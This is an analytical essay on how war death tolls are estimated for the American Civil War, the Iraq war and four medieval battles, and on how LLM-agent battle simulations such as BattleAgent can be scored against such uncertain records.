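The Confederate figure is much less reliable because the army lost many of its records. William Fox, a former Union officer, added up reports of men killed or mortally wounded and reached 94,000, which he knew was incomplete. Thomas Livermore, another former Union officer, then estimated that 164,000 had died from disease and accident, by multiplying the Union's deaths from those causes by the ratio of Confederate to Union service. This assumes that both armies faced the same risk. Hacker thinks the risk was higher for the Confederates, since they had less food, clothing and medicine, and more of them came from the countryside, where fewer people had acquired immunity. Among Union recruits, men from rural areas were twice as likely to die of infectious disease as men from towns.

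Nearly two-thirds of the Confederate total therefore comes from a simple model, so a researcher who scores simulated Confederate losses against that total is largely comparing one model with another.

About two-thirds of deaths in the American Civil War were from causes other than combat. If a simulation in which soldiers die only in battle produces 620,000 dead, its battles are about three times too deadly, even though its total matches the historical estimate.

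### From two censuses to a death toll

Hacker instead compared the US censuses of 1860 and 1870. Men aged 20 to 24 in 1860 were 30 to 34 in 1870. If nobody in this group had entered or left the country, and census takers had found everyone both times, the difference between the two counts would be the number who died. Hacker started with native-born white people because few of them emigrated, whereas new immigrants would have raised the 1870 count and hidden some of the deaths.

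But census takers missed some people, probably more in 1870 than in 1860. Hacker dealt with this by comparing men with women of the same age. If a census misses equal shares of both, the error cancels out when the women's survival rate is subtracted from the men's. The table shows the result for people aged 20 to 24 at the first census of each decade.

| Decade | Men counted again | Women counted again | Men minus women |
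|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–60 | 81.64% | 78.58% | +3.06 points |
| 1860–70 | 71.72% | 75.70% | −3.98 points |
| 1870–80 | 88.99% | 81.50% | +7.49 points |

In peacetime, men of this age survived at a higher rate than women, which Hacker attributes to tuberculosis, other infections and deaths in childbirth. In the war decade the difference reversed. The excess share of men who died is the normal difference minus the difference in the war decade, with the average of the other two decades taken as normal:

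(3.06 + 7.49) / 2 − (−3.98) = 9.26%

There were 1,055,632 native-born white men aged 20 to 24 in 1860, so about 97,700 of them died who would otherwise have survived the decade. Hacker repeated the calculation for every age group from 10 to 44 and then extended the total to include people the method had left out.

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Native-born white men aged 10 to 44 | 538,842 |
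| Add foreign-born white men, assuming the same death rate | 672,628 |
| Correct for the 6% of white men missing from the 1860 census | 715,562 |
| Add the War Department's figure of 36,000 black Union soldiers | 751,562 |

Deaths among black men had to be estimated separately because the method fails when many women die too. Many black women died in the camps for people who had escaped slavery, and in the upheaval after the war. The total of about 752,000 therefore includes no black civilians.

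### Which assumptions move the total

The total depends most on which decade is treated as normal. It is about 632,000 with the 1850s as the standard and about 871,000 with the 1870s. The correction for people missing from the census matters far less. Raising it from 3.7% to 6.9%, the lowest and highest rates Hacker considers plausible, increases the total only from about 734,000 to 758,000. Hacker's combinations of the extremes of both assumptions ranged from 618,000 to 879,000, but he considers 650,000 to 850,000 more realistic.

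Using women as the baseline introduces smaller errors. If 9,000 white women of these ages died because of the war, the true number of men's deaths is about 9,000 higher than the estimate. Hacker also notes that fewer births during the war may have saved some women from dying in childbirth. By the method's logic, this would make the estimate too high, because better survival among women widens the gap that the method attributes to men's war deaths, but Hacker writes that it would make the estimate too low.

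Hacker used samples of about 1% of the census records. Barceló, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records*, applied the same method to every record and obtained 698,000 deaths, with a range of 647,439 to 748,561. Hacker's preferred figure is just above this range. The two peacetime standards gave much closer results than they had in Hacker's samples, so a good part of the earlier disagreement came from sampling error.

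That range is narrower than the real uncertainty. Its two ends are the totals obtained using the 1850s and then the 1870s as the standard, so it isn't a confidence interval. Barceló and colleagues also kept Hacker's 6% correction, his assumption about foreign-born men and his figure for black soldiers, so an error in any of these would affect both studies.

The uncertainty is much greater for parts of the country. Using a second method that allows for migration between states, Barceló and colleagues estimated 192,160 deaths among native-born white men in eight core Confederate states, with a range of 129,269 to 255,051. That range is about 33% either way, compared with 7% for the national total. A simulation of the Confederate side alone would therefore face a much easier test than a simulation of the whole war.

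The old and new totals also cover different deaths. The traditional 620,000 covers men who died in service, including perhaps 80,000 who, Hacker roughly estimates, would have died in those years even without the war. The census figures leave these out but include veterans who died of wounds or disease before 1870, and men killed in guerrilla fighting. Without the 80,000, the traditional total contains only about 540,000 excess deaths, so the gap between it and Hacker's estimate is closer to 210,000 than to 130,000. A researcher whose simulated soldiers die only between 1861 and 1865 should add some later deaths before comparing the result with 698,000 or 752,000.

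### Three counts of the Iraq war

A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003. Researchers estimate war deaths either by collecting reports of individual deaths or by asking a sample of households who has died (Spagat et al., 2009, *Estimating War Deaths*). They used both methods in Iraq, and three projects produced figures for the period up to mid-2006.

Iraq Body Count collects reports of violent deaths, mainly from the press but also from sources such as morgues and hospitals. It recorded 47,668 civilians killed up to June 2006. Because it counts only documented deaths, its total has no margin of error, but it omits unreported deaths.

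*Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Alkhuzai, Ahmad and colleagues, 2008) reports the results of the Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization carried out. Interviewers questioned 9,345 households in 971 small areas, or clusters, and the answers gave 0.80 violent deaths a year per 1,000 people after the invasion. The researchers raised this rate to 1.09 to allow for heavier losses in another 115 clusters that had been too dangerous to visit. They also assumed that households had failed to report 35% of violent deaths, partly because some households break up after a death. Dividing 1.09 by 0.65 gives about 1.67, which corresponds to 151,000 violent deaths, with a 95% range of 104,000 to 223,000.

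The third project is usually called the *Lancet* survey, after the medical journal that published it. Burnham, Lafta and colleagues (2006), in *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, surveyed 1,849 households in 47 clusters of about 40 neighbouring homes each. They recorded 300 violent deaths after the invasion and estimated 601,027 for the whole country, with a 95% interval of 426,369 to 793,663. Each recorded death represents about 2,000 deaths in the estimate, so a few unusual streets can change the total by tens of thousands.

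Burnham and colleagues also estimated 654,965 excess deaths from all causes. News reports often compare this larger figure with counts of violent deaths alone. The study's interviewers didn't try to distinguish fighters from civilians, because families would probably have hidden this information and asking for it could have endangered the interviewers.

In *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, Spagat (2024) added combatants to Iraq Body Count's figures, which made the sources easier to compare. Spagat also recalculated the results of a later survey, *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (2013), which asked nearly 2,000 households about deaths of household members and siblings.

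| Source | Deaths counted | Estimate to mid-2006 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Violent, civilians only | 47,668 | None |
| Iraq Body Count, with Spagat's additions | Violent | 77,000 | None |
| 2013 survey, siblings | Violent | 71,000 | 50,000–95,000 |
| 2013 survey, household members | Violent | 110,000 | 67,000–160,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | Violent | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
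| *Lancet* survey | Violent | 601,027 | 426,369–793,663 |
| *Lancet* survey | Excess, all causes | 654,965 | 392,979–942,636 |

### The dispute over the *Lancet* survey

The 95% intervals for violent deaths from the Iraq Family Health Survey and the *Lancet* survey don't overlap, so at least one survey must be badly wrong. Such intervals mostly reflect chance variation in who was sampled, and don't account for a biased choice of streets or for families who don't tell interviewers the truth.

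In *Bias in Epidemiological Studies of Conflict Mortality*, Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2008) argue that the *Lancet* survey's choice of streets was biased. The survey teams picked a main street at random, then a residential street crossing it, and began there. People who live near main streets may be more exposed to car bombs and attacks on patrols. Iraq Body Count (2007) raised the same objection and also questioned whether the interviewers had enough time. Burnham and colleagues report that a team of four could typically finish 40 households in a day. They admit that interviewers may have been drawn to badly affected houses but say there is no evidence of it.

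"Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq" defends its estimate mainly by arguing that counts based on reports usually miss most deaths in a war. Apart from Bosnia, it found no conflict in which such counts had recorded more than 20% of the deaths that surveys measured. In Guatemala, newspapers reported over half of political killings in years of little violence and under 5% in the worst years. The survey teams also asked for death certificates in 545 cases and saw them in 501.

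*Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, supports part of this defence. The group argues that small incidents are more likely than large ones to go unrecorded. It corrected its analysis after learning that the public data don't list every source for each death, and concluded that the corrected evidence supported its argument more strongly. Even so, Iraq Body Count would have to miss a great many small incidents to account for the *Lancet* figure.

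Alkhuzai and colleagues compared their Iraq Family Health Survey with the *Lancet* survey. From June 2005 to June 2006, the *Lancet* survey implies 925 violent deaths a day and theirs implies 126. If the *Lancet* figure is right, the Iraq Family Health Survey's interviewers missed 87% of the deaths. The *Lancet* figures also quadrupled over three years, while those from the Iraq Family Health Survey stayed roughly level. The *Lancet* survey placed 26% of violent deaths in Baghdad, compared with 54% in the Iraq Family Health Survey and 60% in Iraq Body Count. The Baghdad comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alkhuzai and colleagues used Iraq Body Count's data to fill in the clusters they couldn't visit.

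In a statement quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Lancet Study Author Assesses New Report on Iraqi Death Toll*, Les Roberts, a co-author of the *Lancet* paper, replied that both surveys found the death rate had at least doubled, so they roughly agreed on excess deaths and differed mainly on how many were violent. The surveys agree less closely on excess deaths than he suggested. In southern and central Iraq, the Iraq Family Health Survey's death rate rose from 3.19 to 6.36 per 1,000 people a year, an increase of about 3.2. The *Lancet* survey's national rate rose from 5.5 to 13.3, an increase of 7.8. Even if the Iraq Family Health Survey missed 35% of all deaths, its increase would be only 4.9.

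The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Gilbert Burnham in 2009 for refusing to disclose how the *Lancet* survey had been done, but did not reject the results. Burnham's university barred him from leading research on human subjects for five years but stood by the findings, according to Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009). Spagat, a long-standing critic of the survey, cites evidence that some of the data were fabricated and says the university did not investigate it.

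Spagat concludes that the *Lancet* figure should be discarded and that the true number was within or near the range of the other sources. He thinks even 151,000 is probably too high, because the two corrections roughly doubled a raw estimate of 73,000 and the argument for the second correction is weak.

The evidence favours the lower figures, since several separate projects, including those with the largest samples, arrived at them. All of these figures could still be too low if families under-report deaths to every survey and the press misses many killings. Alkhuzai and colleagues believed that as many as half of violent deaths might have gone unreported, but even that would leave the total far below 600,000.

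### Scoring one simulated total

The simplest measure, absolute error (the difference between the simulated total and the estimate), works badly when estimates differ by large factors. Suppose a simulation of the Iraq war gives 400,000 violent deaths by mid-2006. Against an estimate of 151,000, its error is 249,000, while a simulation in which nobody dies has an error of only 151,000 and so gets the better score.

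An error on a logarithmic scale avoids this by measuring ratios. For a simulated total S and an estimate E, it is

error = |log₁₀(S / E)|

An error of 0 is a perfect match, 0.3 means the figure is off by a factor of about two in either direction, and 1 means it is off by a factor of ten. The table gives the error of the 400,000 figure against each estimate separately.

| Estimate | Factor between them | Log error | Is 400,000 within the range? |
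|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count with combatants, 77,000 | 5.2 | 0.72 | No range given |
| 2013 survey, household members, 110,000 | 3.6 | 0.56 | No, too high |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, 151,000 | 2.6 | 0.42 | No, too high |
| *Lancet* survey, violent deaths, 601,027 | 1.5 | 0.18 | No, too low |
| *Lancet* survey, excess deaths, 654,965 | 1.6 | 0.21 | Yes |

The simulated total is outside both surveys' ranges for violent deaths. It is above the top of the Iraq Family Health Survey's range, 223,000, and below the bottom of the *Lancet* range, 426,369. It is inside the *Lancet* range for excess deaths, but that comparison is invalid because the simulation counted only violent deaths. It is also inside a wider interval for the *Lancet* survey's violent deaths, 293,339 to 988,101, which Spagat cites from two statisticians who allowed for the small number of clusters. A researcher who chose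 the interval after seeing the simulated total could therefore report either agreement or disagreement with the same survey. Researchers have to choose the interval beforehand, as with the cut-off date for WarAgent's list of wars.

Averaging the estimates before scoring would be worse. The point halfway between 151,000 and 601,027 on a logarithmic scale is about 301,000, which is outside both surveys' published ranges for violent deaths, yet a simulation that produced it would get a perfect score. Averaging the two log errors doesn't help either, because every total between 151,000 and 601,027 then gets the same score, 0.30.

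### Scoring a range of runs

A simulation run 200 times gives 200 totals, and their spread matters as much as their middle. The interval score measures both. Take the range from l to u that contains the central 90% of the runs, and put l, u and the estimate E on the logarithmic scale. With α as the share of runs left outside the range, here 0.1, the score is

- (u − l) if E is between l and u
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − E) if E is below l
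- (u − l) + (2/α) × (E − u) if E is above u

Lower scores are better. The first term penalises a wide range and the second penalises a miss, here by 20 times its size. The factor is 20 because a 90% range should leave 5% of the probability, or one in 20, beyond each end. Extending one end by a small amount always adds that amount to the score, and it subtracts 20 times as much whenever the true value is beyond that end. The extension therefore lowers the expected score only if the chance of the true value being there is more than one in 20, so a simulation gets the best expected score by giving the 90% range that matches its own probabilities.

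The table scores three invented simulations.

| Central 90% of runs | Against 77,000 (Iraq Body Count with combatants) | Against 151,000 (Iraq Family Health Survey) | Against 601,027 (*Lancet* survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 220,000 | 2.61 | 0.34 | 9.07 |
| 300,000 to 530,000 | 12.06 | 6.21 | 1.34 |
| 20,000 to 2,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The third simulation's range includes every estimate, so it would pass any test that checked only whether the record fell inside that range. However, the range rules out very little, as its score of 2.00 shows. The first simulation is the best if the Iraq Family Health Survey is right and the worst if the *Lancet* survey is right, a difference that averaging the three columns would hide.

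The estimates are uncertain too, so the scores should be recalculated at both ends of each survey's range. For the *Lancet* survey, the second simulation then scores between 0.25 and 3.75. A small difference in score between two simulations therefore means little here.

### The chance of hitting a wide range

A more lenient researcher might count a simulated total as correct if it falls anywhere between the lowest and highest bounds of the two main surveys, 104,000 and 793,663. A blind guess would often pass this test. Suppose someone draws a number evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 1,000,000, so that it is as likely to be below 100,000 as above. The chance that it passes is

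log₁₀(793,663 / 104,000) / log₁₀(1,000,000 / 10,000) = 0.883 / 2 = 44%

A blind guess passes 44% of the time and a simulation can pass at most 100% of the time, so a pass favours the simulation by at most 2.3 to 1. About a third of the guesses that pass fall in the gap between the two surveys, as the 400,000 did. A blind guess has a 17% chance of falling within the Iraq Family Health Survey's range, so passing a test that used only that range would favour the simulation by up to 6 to 1.

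The figure of 44% depends on how much the guesser knows. Someone who knew that the toll was between 100,000 and 1,000,000 would pass 88% of the time, and a language model trained on the news coverage has at least that much information. The baseline should therefore be a guess by someone with the same background information as the model.

The Civil War total is a much harder target. The three main estimates all lie within Hacker's extreme range of 618,000 to 879,000, and a guess drawn in the same way from 100,000 to 10,000,000 would land there only about 8% of the time. A pass could therefore be evidence of up to 13 to 1 in the model's favor, if the model hadn't read the answer. But the figure of 620,000 appears in a great many books, and both census studies suggest that it is too low. A simulation with LLM agents that ended very close to 620,000 would be suspicious, because a model recalling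 the total from memory would give the most printed figure even if it was wrong.

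## Four medieval battles

Researchers could estimate losses in the wars in America and Iraq by comparing censuses or questioning households, but the evidence for losses in a medieval battle may be only a chronicler's round number or a list of dead knights. *BattleAgent* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce such losses with LLM agents. It simulated Falkirk (1298), where Edward I of England defeated the Scots under William Wallace, and three English victories over the French in the Hundred Years War: Crécy (1346), Poitiers (1356) and Agincourt (1415).

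They published the work as a preprint in April 2024 and as a shorter conference paper in November 2024. The preprint describes the simulation in detail and judges the results battle by battle. The conference paper adds a table of simulated losses. Both compare the simulation with published figures for the real battles, and some of those figures changed between versions.

### How BattleAgent fights a battle

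Each army starts as a single agent with a profile covering its command structure, morale and discipline, strategy, weapons, size, composition and location. The agent gets a written description of the battlefield, with positions on a grid in units of ten yards, and models that can process images also get a map. Time advances in steps of 15 minutes. In each step, an agent observes the terrain and nearby units, then picks from 51 permitted actions, such as "Deploy Longbows", "Charge Cavalry" and "Tactical Retreat".

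Agents can also divide their forces. In one printed example, a French agent with 6,000 men creates a unit of 500 light cavalry to harass the English archers and another of 4,000 heavy cavalry to prepare for a charge. Each new unit becomes an agent with its own mission. Units can later merge with other friendly units or leave the field.

Lin and colleagues ran every battle five times with each of three models as commander, 60 runs in all. The models were Claude-3 Opus, GPT-4 and GPT-4-vision, a version of GPT-4 that also accepts images as input. Each run continued until the losses on both sides stopped rising.

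In the conference paper, Lin and colleagues report that the models had a limited understanding of distance, which affected where they moved. The preprint gives inconsistent figures for how far an agent can see, first 10,000 metres, which would cover most of a medieval battlefield, and later 1,000 metres. Distance matters for the losses because an archer's effect depends on how far away the target is.

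### A language model decides how many die

When one agent attacks another, a separate copy of GPT-4, which Lin and colleagues call the observer, estimates the losses on both sides. Its prompt includes the size and composition of the units, what each is doing, the distance between them, the terrain, and facts about the weapons from sources such as Wikipedia. The paper gives no formula for calculating the number of dead from these facts, so the total for a run is the sum of many guesses by GPT-4. Comparing that total with the historical record tests those guesses at least as much as the commanders' decisions.

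The total also depends on how long the fighting lasts. Suppose the observer removes 2% of an army's remaining men in every step. An army of 12,000 then loses 12,000 × (1 − 0.98¹²), or about 2,580 men, in three hours, and about 4,610 in six. Chroniclers rarely recorded the length of a battle to the hour, so even if the 2% rate were right, a researcher would struggle to tell which total is correct.

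Battles that Claude-3 commanded were far bloodier than the others. GPT-4 seems to have been the observer in every run, so the observer's estimate of losses from a given attack should not depend on the choice of commander. Claude-3's armies probably attacked more often or broke off later, though Lin and colleagues don't investigate this. They recommend replacing the observer with an expert system, a program with specialist knowledge of the weapons and tactics.

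### Hindsight in the army profiles

Lin and colleagues anonymised the prompts by removing dates and the names of countries, leaders and places. The English profile for Crécy still describes an army of 10,000 that favours high ground and includes longbowmen, men-at-arms (armoured fighters, often of high rank), hobelars (light horsemen) and a few cannon. A reader who knows the period would probably recognise it. The paper reports no test of whether the models recognised it, such as the recall tests economists use.

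The profile also includes favourable judgements of the English army: "High morale and strict discipline", experienced commanders, "tactical innovations and effective use of the longbow", and a bow that can pierce armour. Some of this may be accurate, but historians describe an army this way after it has won, and nobody on the field that morning could have known how well the tactics would work.

The simulated French commander's reasoning also shows this kind of knowledge. In the printed example, its mission is to charge. It reasons that English longbows are the greatest danger to its heavily armoured knights, decides against a frontal attack and plans to go round the flank. At the real Crécy, French knights famously charged the archers, and that mistake decided the battle. The agent may have avoided it because its prompt described the threat so well, or because GPT-4's training data included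 accounts of Crécy.

This objection is weaker for the later battles. Livingstone and Witzel write in *‘Banners, advance!’* that by 1356 England had won battle after battle with the longbow, so it is fair for a French commander at Poitiers to know about it. A prompt can still give the archers too much weight. The Society of Ancients, a wargaming club that refought Poitiers in 2008, described the battle as "a very close run thing" fought mostly hand to hand. It warned players against setting up the game so that English archers shoot down the French from prepared positions.

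Falkirk shows how hindsight could change a profile. Edward's army had run short of food while it waited for supply ships. Its wage lists also record over 3,000 fewer foot soldiers at the start of the period that includes the battle than in the period before. A profile written on the eve of the battle would probably have described a hungry army that was losing men, but a writer who knew that the army had won might well have left this out.

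Researchers can check for hindsight in two simple ways. They can write the profiles only from documents older than the battle. They can also swap the descriptions of morale and tactics between the two armies while keeping the numbers and weapons the same. If the losses swap too, the descriptions are determining the outcome. This is a concern because, in WarAgent's experiments, changing a few phrases affected the outcome more than tripling an army did.

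### Simulated and published losses

The table gives the average loss over five runs, with the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs varied. The last two columns give the figures that Lin and colleagues cite for the real battles in each version of the paper.

| Army | Claude-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4-vision | Cited in the preprint | Cited in the conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crécy, French | 19,200 ± 8,300 | 10,100 ± 2,500 | 14,000 ± 2,500 | 10,000–15,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
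| Crécy, English | 7,700 ± 2,500 | 3,800 ± 2,000 | 4,500 ± 2,000 | A few hundred to 2,000 | 100–300 |
| Poitiers, French | 10,100 ± 2,300 | 6,800 ± 1,000 | 4,800 ± 1,800 | 4,500 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Poitiers, English | 3,600 ± 1,300 | 1,900 ± 700 | 2,300 ± 500 | 40 men-at-arms | 40 |
| Agincourt, French | 27,500 ± 5,000 | 5,300 ± 400 | 8,300 ± 100 | 4,000–10,000 | 4,000–10,000 |
| Agincourt, English | 5,700 ± 100 | 2,800 ± 100 | 2,900 ± 100 | Up to 600 | 100–1,500 |
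| Falkirk, Scottish | 5,400 ± 400 | 2,200 ± 1,000 | 2,000 ± 1,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Falkirk, English | 8,100 ± 1,600 | 1,900 ± 700 | 1,900 ± 900 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When GPT-4 or GPT-4-vision commands the armies, the defeated army's simulated losses are close to the cited figures in all four battles. The simulated English losses are much too high in all three battles against the French. GPT-4's average of 3,800 at Crécy is nearly twice the highest figure cited in the preprint and almost 13 times the highest cited in the conference paper. At Poitiers, its 1,900 is almost 50 times the cited 40.

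The change in the cited figures also changes which simulations count as successful. Claude-3's 19,200 French losses at Crécy are too high by the preprint's figures but well within the conference paper's range. GPT-4's 6,800 at Poitiers is about 50% higher than the preprint's figure but inside the later range, while GPT-4-vision's 4,800 is close to the preprint's figure but slightly below the later range. The revised English losses at Crécy don't favour the simulation, so there is no sign that Lin and colleagues chose the new figures to make it look more accurate. Neither version explains why the numbers differ.

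For Crécy, the preprint reports that 2.4 French soldiers fell for each English one with Claude-3, 2.75 with GPT-4 and 3.5 with GPT-4-vision. (The averages in the later table give slightly different ratios of 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1.) It concludes that the two GPT-4 models come closer to the historical record. But its own historical ranges imply a ratio of at least 5 (10,000 to 2,000), and the conference paper's ranges imply at least 33.

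The simulated ratios are about what one would expect if neither side had an advantage. The English profile has 10,000 men, and the preprint puts the French army at 20,000 to 35,000. If both armies lost the same share of their men, the ratio of French to English losses would be between 2 and 3.5, and all three simulated ratios are in that range.

The comparison for Agincourt is worse. The preprint gives the English about 6,000 men and the French 12,000 to 36,000. In GPT-4's runs the English lose 2,800 men, or 47% of their army, and the French lose 5,300, or 15% to 44% of theirs. The preprint reports a higher "casualty rate" for the French and counts this as agreement with history, but the French lose only more men, not a larger share of their army. In Claude-3's runs the English lose 95% of their men. The preprint describes Claude-3's losses as too high for both armies, but mentions near-annihilation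 only for the French.

The papers also don't report who won the simulated battles. The loss figures don't show who won, because an English army that lost nearly half its men might have held the field or fled.

### What a casualty means here

Part of the excess arises because a simulated unit shrinks when its men die or are wounded, while the cited figures are mostly for deaths. If only one in four of the simulated casualties died, GPT-4's English dead at Poitiers would number 475, still 12 times the cited 40. The French dead at Crécy would fall to about 2,500, a quarter of the lowest cited figure. Any correction large enough to fix the English losses would therefore make the French losses far too low.

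The figure of 40 is also incomplete because it covers only men-at-arms. If ten times as many archers and other soldiers died, the English dead would number 440, and GPT-4's average would still be over four times too high.

The French figure for Poitiers has a similar problem. One passage of the preprint gives around 4,500 French soldiers "killed", and another gives more than 4,500 men-at-arms "killed or captured". If 2,000 of the 4,500 were prisoners, for example, only 2,500 died, and GPT-4's figure of 6,800 would be 2.7 times the actual number instead of 1.5 times.

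### Why the simulated winners lose so many men

In the simulation, two armies wear each other down through repeated exchanges. Medieval battles usually worked differently. Ellis-Gorman explains in *Men of Iron pt. 3*, a review of a board game about medieval warfare, that relatively few soldiers died in the main fighting. Most died in the pursuit, after one side's morale collapsed and its men fled, so the winners lost few men.

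Suppose an army of 6,000 fights one of 15,000, and each loses 2% of its men in the main fighting, which is 120 and 300 men respectively. The larger army then breaks, and the pursuers kill 30% of its remaining men, another 4,410. The final losses are 120 against 4,710, a ratio of 39 to 1, although neither side had an advantage until the larger army broke. Repeated exchanges can produce such a ratio only if the observer gives one side an enormous advantage at every step.

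BattleAgent's agents can retreat, but the 43 permitted actions listed in the preprint don't include pursuing a fleeing enemy, surrendering or taking prisoners. The eight unlisted actions might include one of these. No rule makes an army break, either. In the printed examples, one French unit that has lost 3,800 of its 12,000 men is still carrying out a flanking attack.

Commercial games have the same weakness. In some, soldiers fight until they die, and ACOUP's *Total Generalship* (2022) points out that games that simulate morale tend to set an army's breaking point very high. Claude-3's results, in which nearly all the English die at Agincourt, resemble those of a game where armies never break. A morale rule might reduce the winners' losses, but Lin and colleagues don't try one.

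These errors are evidence against one form of outcome leakage. A model that repeated what it had read about Crécy or Poitiers would have given the English a few hundred dead. The observer evidently wasn't copying the losses, though the commanders may still have recognised the battles.

### Where the published figures come from

A simulated casualty figure can't be more accurate than the record it has to match, and the record covers the upper classes better. According to the chronicler Jean Froissart, Edward III sent out lords and heralds after Crécy, and they identified the noble dead by their coats of arms. Froissart puts the dead at 1,200 knights and about 30,000 common men. The first number could come from a count, but the second can hardly be more than a guess, and Froissart was a child when the battle was fought in 1346. The upper end of the conference paper's range for the French dead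 is also 30,000.

Letters survive from the Poitiers campaign, some by men who were there. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Animated Maps*, most of them, such as Bartholomew Burghersh's dispatch, only listed the names and numbers of casualties and prisoners. Such letters are closer to the event than a chronicle. But the winners had much more reason to record important prisoners, who were worth a ransom, than to count dead archers.

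Army size also matters because it is an input to the simulation. The research database EBSCO gives the French army at Agincourt as 20,000 to 30,000, compared with 12,000 to 36,000 in the preprint. Claude-3's figure of 27,500 French losses is larger than the whole army at the lower end of either range. Any comparison of loss rates at Agincourt therefore depends on the army size the program used, which the papers don't give.

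Edward I's clerks kept wage lists for the English infantry at Falkirk. The lists record 25,781 paid foot soldiers up to 20 July 1298 and 22,497 in the next period, which included the battle on 22 July. Pilling (2018), in *Stoned grunts!*, argued that desertion alone could not explain the loss of 3,284 men and that most of them were probably casualties of the battle. Pilling (2019), in *Wine to the infantry...or not*, instead placed the drop in the 24 hours before the battle and attributed it to desertion by hungry men.

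The later reading is better. The second list begins on 21 July, the day before the battle, so a drop already present at its start can't include men killed in the battle. The same number has been cited both for about 3,000 English casualties and for no casualties. The lists do show that Edward had over 22,000 paid foot soldiers, besides his cavalry, whereas the preprint puts the whole English army at 12,000 to 15,000.

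Direct records of English losses at Falkirk survive only for the cavalry. An expenses roll, which covers only the paid cavalry, records over a hundred dead horses. This is probably the firmest figure for English losses in the battle. According to Pilling, only two English knights died, along with a few squires.

No wage lists exist for Wallace's army, and the chroniclers' figures for the Scottish dead are wild. Pilling lists 50,000, 60,000 and 100,000. A chronicle from the abbey of Meaux, translated in Twenty Trees' *22nd July 1298 Battle of Falkirk*, gives 22,000, and an English bishop's official report gives 200 men-at-arms and 20,000 infantry. All of these exceed the 5,000 to 8,000 men the preprint gives for the whole Scottish army. Pilling halves the bishop's infantry figure to reach "a very rough estimate" of 10,000.

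The preprint gives the Scottish losses as "between 2,000", with no second number, so the other end of a range may be missing. *Falkirk I*, a report by the Battlefields Trust, a British charity that works to preserve battlefields, lists the losses as "uncertain".

The preprint also includes 30 soldier agents, which follow orders and write an account of their experiences at each step. Lin and colleagues turned these accounts into pictures of the most common words, such as "death" and "chaos" for the English and "death" and "fear" for the French. The accounts can hardly be checked against the historical record, since most of the infantry at Falkirk appear in it only as numbers on a payroll. The conference paper leaves out the soldier agents.

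### Was the match at Falkirk an accident?

Falkirk is the simulation's best result. GPT-4 gave 2,200 Scottish and 1,900 English losses, GPT-4-vision gave 2,000 and 1,900, and both versions of the paper cite 2,000 for each side. The preprint calls the GPT-4 results "very close".

GPT-4's match with the cited English losses at Falkirk is probably accidental. It also gave 1,900 English losses at Poitiers, with the same standard deviation of 700, where the cited figure is 40. Its averages for Crécy and Agincourt were 3,800 and 2,800. All four averages are within a factor of two of the 2,000 cited for Falkirk, so any of them would have looked like a fair match. The cited English losses are highest at Falkirk and lowest at Poitiers, but GPT-4 gave the same average for both.

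The spread between runs weakens the match further. With five runs and a standard deviation of 700, the true average for GPT-4's English losses could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 2,800. A recorded figure of 1,200 or 2,600 would have been just as compatible with the result.

The cited 2,000 is doubtful. British Battles' *King Edward I’s resounding defeat of William Wallace’s Scots army*, a popular account, puts the English dead "probably in the hundreds" and the Scottish dead at several thousand. It gives no source for these estimates, but they fit the general pattern that Ellis-Gorman describes better than equal losses do. If the true English figure was 500, say, then GPT-4 overestimated English losses at Falkirk almost fourfold, as it did in the other three battles. Its estimate would seem accurate only because the cited figure happened to be too high by the same amount.

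Another possible explanation is that the model recalled the figure, since some reference works also print 2,000 dead on each side. But recall isn't needed to explain it, because the same model gives 1,900 for a battle where no such figure exists.

The simulation did better on Scottish losses. GPT-4's average of 2,200 is much lower than its French losses in the other battles, so the simulation did respond to some difference between them. The obvious candidate is army size, since the Scots had 5,000 to 8,000 men and the French at least 12,000. If the true Scottish losses were nearer Pilling's rough figure of 10,000, GPT-4's average would not match them either.

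### A baseline from fixed loss rates

A simple baseline can show how much of the agreement comes from army size alone. It applies one loss rate to every losing army and another to every winning army. The rates for each battle are averages from the other three, so the battle's own losses don't enter its prediction.

Using the midpoints of the preprint's ranges, the losers lost 45% of their men at Crécy (12,500 of 27,500), 29% at Agincourt (7,000 of 24,000) and 31% at Falkirk (2,000 of 6,500). Applying the average of 35% to the 15,000 French at Poitiers gives a loss of about 5,300, compared with the cited 4,500. GPT-4 gave 6,800 and GPT-4-vision 4,800.

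The winners' death rates are 9% at Crécy, 5% at Agincourt and 15% at Falkirk, if "a few hundred" is read as 300 and "up to 600" as a range from zero to 600. Their average of just under 10% gives 580 English dead at Poitiers. That is over 14 times the cited 40, but GPT-4's prediction is more than three times as far off.

The table gives the typical error over the four battles. This is the average log error, as for the Iraq totals, converted back into a factor, so 1 is a perfect match. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the conference paper's losses and the preprint's army sizes.

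| Method | Losing armies, preprint figures | Winning armies, preprint figures | Losing armies, conference figures | Winning armies, conference figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss rates | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4-vision | 1.1 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Claude-3 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 2.1 | 17.8 |

GPT-4-vision beats the rule on the losing armies with both sets of figures, and GPT-4 matches or beats it. This is a modest success for the simulation, but the margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the record, where cited figures for a single army can differ by a factor of three. The rule does badly on the winning armies, but all three models do worse.

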